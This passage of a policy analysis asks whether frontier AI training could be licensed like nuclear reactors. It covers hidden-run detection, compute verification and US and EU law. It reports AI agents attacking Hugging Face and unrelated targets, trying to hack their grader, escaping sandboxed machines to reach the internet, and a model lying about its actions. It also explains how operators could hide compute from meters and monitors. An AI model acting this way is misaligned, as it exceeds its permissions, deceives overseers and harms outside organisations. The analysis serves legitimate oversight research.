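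Random checks could detect a hidden run that is hard to find from the chip-hour account, because one chip holding evidence of the run is enough to expose it. The following estimate applies Shavit's formula to the illustrative fleet of a million chips. Suppose a hidden run continues for another 10^26 FLOP after passing the threshold and lasts a year. It needs at least 7,900 chips, or 0.79 per cent of the fleet. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will save at least one in any 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.75 per cent chance of revealing the run. The chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.9925^*n*, which falls to 10 per cent after about 305 checks, or roughly 25 a month over the year.

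Detecting a smaller training run among a larger stock of chips takes far more inspection. To detect runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year, assuming a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips a year per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With Epoch's figure of 20.2 million chips and Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, it would take about 470.

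These numbers depend on every chip being on the register and running the logging firmware. Shavit presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 might lack the necessary security features, and he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or doing other scientific work. Until someone found one, he wrote, the scheme would have to let owners keep some chips out of it. Inspectors also needed a reliable test for forged transcripts, because without one an owner could produce a legal-looking history for an illegal model.

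### Recognising training from outside

By 2026 researchers had made progress on one of Shavit's problems, telling training apart from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Their classifier was about 98 per cent accurate on average, even when the operator tried to disguise training, but it caught only 43 per cent of cases using the disguise that was hardest to detect. A more basic problem is that the readings come from software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

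An inspector's own sensor avoids this weakness. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly each time it updates the model's weights. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training. The program detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, which rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the dip.

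Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method closer to a licence inspection. The monitor learns what the operator's declared workloads look like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't have to learn what forbidden training looks like. On one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

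The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work that it learns from. If the recordings leave out a legitimate task, the monitor may raise alarms whenever the chip does that task, and the inspector will notice the mistake. If the recordings include AI training, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training runs they had arranged themselves.

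An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which inspectors investigate before they accuse anyone. If each of a million chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 110,000 an hour and would need a way to set priorities. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain, because it comes from a single alarm and the chip was doing declared work, rather than idling, for less than half an hour of the test. A regulator could also ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raised alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and fitted on one chip.

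The evidence is even weaker for whole data centres. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a site's total power use, but they generated the power data with a mathematical model instead of measuring a real site.

### How much work a power meter can miss

The chip-hour account requires measuring how much computing a chip has done, which is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied whether power readings could provide this measurement on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. They assumed that the inspector had a perfect power meter and could confirm that the declared work took place and which number format it used. Even then, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity, and possibly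 as much as 116 per cent. The upper figure can exceed 100 because they measured capacity in the declared number format, and a chip can do more operations in a simpler one.

The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under several further conditions. The inspector would have to rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can yet verify. The hidden work would also have to resemble one of two kinds the researchers had measured. They gave no result for a whole data centre. If the 5.9 per cent limit applied to the illustrative fleet of a million chips, it would allow about 7×10^26 FLOP of hidden work a year, seven times the Californian threshold.

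## Whether a licence could hold back an AI training run

Nothing in the Atomic Energy Act covers AI training, so Congress would have to pass a new law to require a permit for it. Section 101 applies to equipment that uses special nuclear material or atomic energy, and AI chips use only electricity. If a reactor on the same site supplies that electricity, as Aalo plans in Idaho, the reactor may need an NRC licence but the chips don't. The Act's secrecy rules are slightly more relevant. If a model worked out a new way to enrich uranium, its output would probably be Restricted Data, but the government would control that output and not the training run.

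### What the law required in December 2026

No federal law required companies to get permission for a training run of any size. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed that September, is also voluntary.

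California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers a company once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can seek fines from a company that neglects these duties. The Act doesn't require companies to apply for permission to train a model, so the state has no power to refuse a training run.

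The European Union can require notice earlier, possibly before training begins. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it usually knows in advance because it has to reserve chips long before a large run. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before it trains. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model on the European market.

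Companies' own policies went further than these laws. OpenAI's plan for complying with both laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. When OpenAI published the plan in May, it said some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development. But a company can rewrite its own policy, unlike a licence condition.

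### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's system also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. In September an OpenAI research model briefly got online through another misconfiguration. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*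 reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These models caused harm while their developers were training or testing them, so a licence required only for release would not have applied. The damage was small. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He gave no calculation to support this forecast.

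Both companies then stopped some of their work. In pretraining, an AI model learns by predicting text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward it for completing tasks.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | RL resumed on 1 October |
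| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August pause to the July attack and to early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Anthropic wanted time to protect its next model's weights and improve the model's behaviour, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

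These pauses delayed the companies' work and nobody had ordered them, but each company decided which work to exempt and when to resume. NIST, by contrast, could not restart its damaged reactor until the NRC allowed it. A voluntary pause also leaves competitors free to continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

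### Bills before Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its model.

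The bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, so it seems to reach the period before release. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and a company could argue that a half-trained model isn't one yet. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer could train a model and use it internally without approval, as long as it cooperated with the programme. The fine might not deter a rich company. At $2 an hour per chip, the illustrative run of 5×10^26 FLOP costs about $700 million, and refusing to cooperate for all 145 days would add $145 million at the minimum rate.

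The Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions licensing only as a subject on which the Energy Secretary should make recommendations within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supported the bill as a foundation for later rules. Congress had not enacted it by February 2026.

Three later proposals would give the government more direct powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two House bills from July. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies,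 override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, comes closest to nuclear licensing. It would ban systems that exceed human abilities across most tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and buildings to regulators. Offenders could get 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders said he modelled on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would require approval for each release, but the published summaries don't mention approval for each training run. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to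 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants companies to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, and the authorities to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.

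Most of these proposals would let training begin unless an official finds a reason to stop it, whereas nuclear law doesn't let a reactor start until the NRC has made its findings. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure.

### Applying for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP

If Congress passed a law modelled on nuclear licensing, a company applying to carry out the illustrative run on 100,000 chips would need to submit a safety analysis. AI developers' closest equivalent is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to developing a system, including training it. Belfield suggested that companies submit a safety case before each frontier run, and that regulators might eventually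 approve runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

OpenAI adopted part of this idea on 28 September 2026. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only RL. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they say developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, set thresholds that block a run when the model too often recognises that it is being tested, and keep records that an agent can't alter.

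An AI developer's worst-case accident could be that the model tries to escape, and the developer would have to show that the containment would hold. But AI has no equivalent of the 1-rem limit for research reactors, and whether the containment would hold depends on how good the finished model is at hacking. Researchers can predict fairly well how much more compute will improve a model's ability to predict text, but not which dangerous skills it will gain. A regulator could therefore check the containment plan, but not the estimate of how dangerous the model will be.

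An AI regulator could license training in two steps, as the NRC does for reactors. It would license pretraining first and leave some questions for a second licence before reinforcement learning, when developers train the model to act as an agent.

The first licence would depend mainly on security, because pretraining already produces weights worth stealing. The regulator could inspect the company's security measures. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. By the second licence, the company would have spent heavily, and the regulator would face the pressure that the trade unions described in the Lake Erie reactor case.

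### Limits on compute and tools

The licence would cap the run at 5×10^26 FLOP and forbid the model from using the live internet. The regulator could check how much compute the declared run used, but would find it much harder to rule out a second run elsewhere.

The internet ban looks easier to enforce, since inspectors can examine a network. OpenAI has already adopted one, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting whole clusters off from the internet during frontier training. OpenAI then used its strongest models to look for ways out. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

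OpenAI was right to look for these weaknesses, but the results show that such a condition differs from a limit on enrichment. Uranium at 8 per cent stays at 8 per cent unless somebody enriches it further, whereas a model in training could become better at getting past the network controls. A test that the network passed in the first month might therefore mean little in the fifth. The regulator would need fresh tests throughout the run, using models at least as capable as the one in training.

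### Where the run would stop

The regulator could base hold points on compute. OpenAI's early safety policy called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the online post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. The illustrative run would reach hold points for tests at 1×10^26, 2×10^26 and 4×10^26 FLOP after about 29, 58 and 116 days of training.

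The spacing of the stops matters because abilities can appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* cites research in which the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. Compute in the illustrative run also grows fivefold between the Californian threshold and the end of the run, so without stops a new ability could develop fully before anyone noticed. Stops at each doubling would give the regulator two chances to see it developing.

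Stopping a training run costs the developer less than a delay costs the owner of a power plant, because the developer can save the model and use the chips for something else, such as answering customers' questions. If all 100,000 chips stood idle, though, three ten-day stops would cost $144 million at $2 per chip per hour, about a fifth of the cost of the run.

Stopping points based on a model's abilities would be more useful than ones based on compute. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form of ability-based stopping points. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company delays development until they are. The essay presents this as something regulators could enforce.

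Some of the evidence needed for such stops exists. OpenAI decided on 7 August, before releasing Astra, that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and its tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in time to cancel the release. But a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something, because the testers may have missed the right method or the model may have recognised the test. Kasirzadeh (2024) also found, in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, that companies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. Reactor operators can plot neutron counts to see how close a reactor is to criticality, but AI developers have no such curve for most dangerous abilities.

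### Inspectors and the power to halt

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, examine how it trained its models and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

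Bank supervisors, however, work for the government and have legal powers, whereas the AI evaluators depend on the company's invitation. By late November Anthropic had started working with some evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the companies were not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A statute could deal with this by giving inspectors a right of entry and punishing those who leak.

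Outside evaluators have already been useful. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI may already have known about and fixed the problems, but it had resumed RL three weeks earlier without needing the evaluators' consent. TRISO-X, by contrast, needs written notice from the NRC before it brings in uranium.

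AI companies have most of the evidence an inspector would need, in logs, test results and alerts. NRC inspectors at NIST also had plenty of documents, but they missed the faulty latch checks because they rarely watched the work. An inspector embedded in an AI company could watch far more of the work, but would need computers to help follow thousands of agents.

The technical means of halting a run also exist. By August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. This monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered, according to Help Net Security. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

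So the slow part is the decision, which can take up to an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. A regulator would need the same alerts as the company and the power to issue orders that take effect immediately, as the NRC can. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk might be too strict, because an official who saw the start of the Hugging Face attack could reasonably have judged it serious but not catastrophic.

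### The case for approval in advance

The simplest argument for licensing training is that the 2026 attacks came before release. A licence for release would also not stop a company from using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Requiring approval in advance also makes the company prove its case before it has a finished model and customers waiting. If the regulator is unsure, training cannot start. Under a law that only allows officials to intervene, the regulator has to collect enough evidence to justify stopping the run, and the company holds most of that evidence.

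A common rule would also let each company take precautions without worrying that its rivals would skip them. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei proposes legislation with a waiting period rather than a licence. Anthropic is also trying out a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on improving its successors. He compares the idea to a reactor's control rod. A nuclear hold point would be stricter, because it lasts until the inspectors are satisfied, whereas his proposed waiting period ends on a set date unless an agency extends it.

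### Licensing what nobody can predict

The most serious objection is that regulators would be judging a danger they can't measure. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that rules made too early could be badly designed, and that research on AI risks might take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt imperfect safety practices quickly and keep revising them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wanted regulators to start with broad principles and close supervision, and to write detailed rules as they gained expertise.

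Supporters of licensing can reply that ignorance about a danger is a poor reason to let it grow unchecked. A licence can also work without a prediction of what the model will do, by limiting what the model has access to, requiring tests at each stage and allowing the next stage only after the previous one has gone well. The start-up of a new reactor follows the same pattern.

That reply works less well when the regulator refuses a licence outright, because it has to defend its refusals in court. The NRC can point to a dose limit, but an AI regulator would have to explain why a model that didn't yet exist was too dangerous to train, and a judge might find its reasons arbitrary. Congress could help by writing the required safeguards into the statute, so that the regulator could refuse a licence because one was missing.

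### Months of review

The Paducah enrichment licence took 17 months from the main application, which the NRC considered fast. The illustrative run could have finished more than three times in that period. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates this mismatch in speed with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to hurry a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello.

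Few companies would apply, though. Belfield expected five to ten companies to each carry out one or two frontier runs a year, or 5 to 20 applications a year in total. That estimate now looks low if each RL run needs its own licence, because companies can carry out several on the same pretrained model. OpenAI hopes to do so with the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra.

A regulator could save time by licensing a company's training site and methods once, then reviewing only what changed. Reactor owners already work under such a rule, and the San Onofre steam generators show the risk of letting the company alone decide which changes matter. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision, but the statute would have to say whether training could start if the regulator missed it. If training could start, the licence would amount to a waiting period. If it couldn't, the regulator would have less reason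 to hurry.

### Who would benefit

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier companies would suit those that can afford large legal teams. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off.

The cost of applying is probably a smaller problem than the timing. Even a $10 million application would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of a $700 million run, and companies that train smaller models wouldn't need a licence. But a company that trained its best model before the law took effect could go on selling it while a newcomer waited for permission. Congress could reduce this advantage by making existing developers apply for their next runs on the same terms.

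Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. The AEC had trouble regulating an industry it was also supposed to promote, and an AI regulator that relied on the companies for its experts could have similar trouble. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards might be useful, but a regulator that simply adopted them would let the largest companies write the licence conditions for their competitors.

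### Leaving the country, or the regulator

A company refused permission in the United States might train its model abroad, and foreign rivals might carry on. The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back.

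An American licence could apply to American companies wherever they trained, and the government could deny chips to sites that didn't accept inspection. These controls wouldn't stop a country that already had enough chips. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 17-month review could therefore use up the whole lead, though a 60-day review would not.

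The government could also let favoured companies bypass its own regulator. The Energy Department did this for test reactors in 2025 by treating them as research under contract, and it could describe a frontier training run as research even more easily. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the AI testing programme in the same department, which also has an interest in using the models.

Some exemption would be hard to avoid, since the military will not ask a civilian regulator before training a secret model. Congress could still require the same security, tests and hold points for exempt runs as for licensed ones, and have someone outside the sponsoring department check them. The 1974 limit on the Energy Department's reactor exemption left room for argument because it depends on whether a reactor is for research or commercial demonstration. An AI statute would be harder to evade if it defined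 exempt runs by who owns the finished model and who can use it, rather than by the company's stated purpose for training it.
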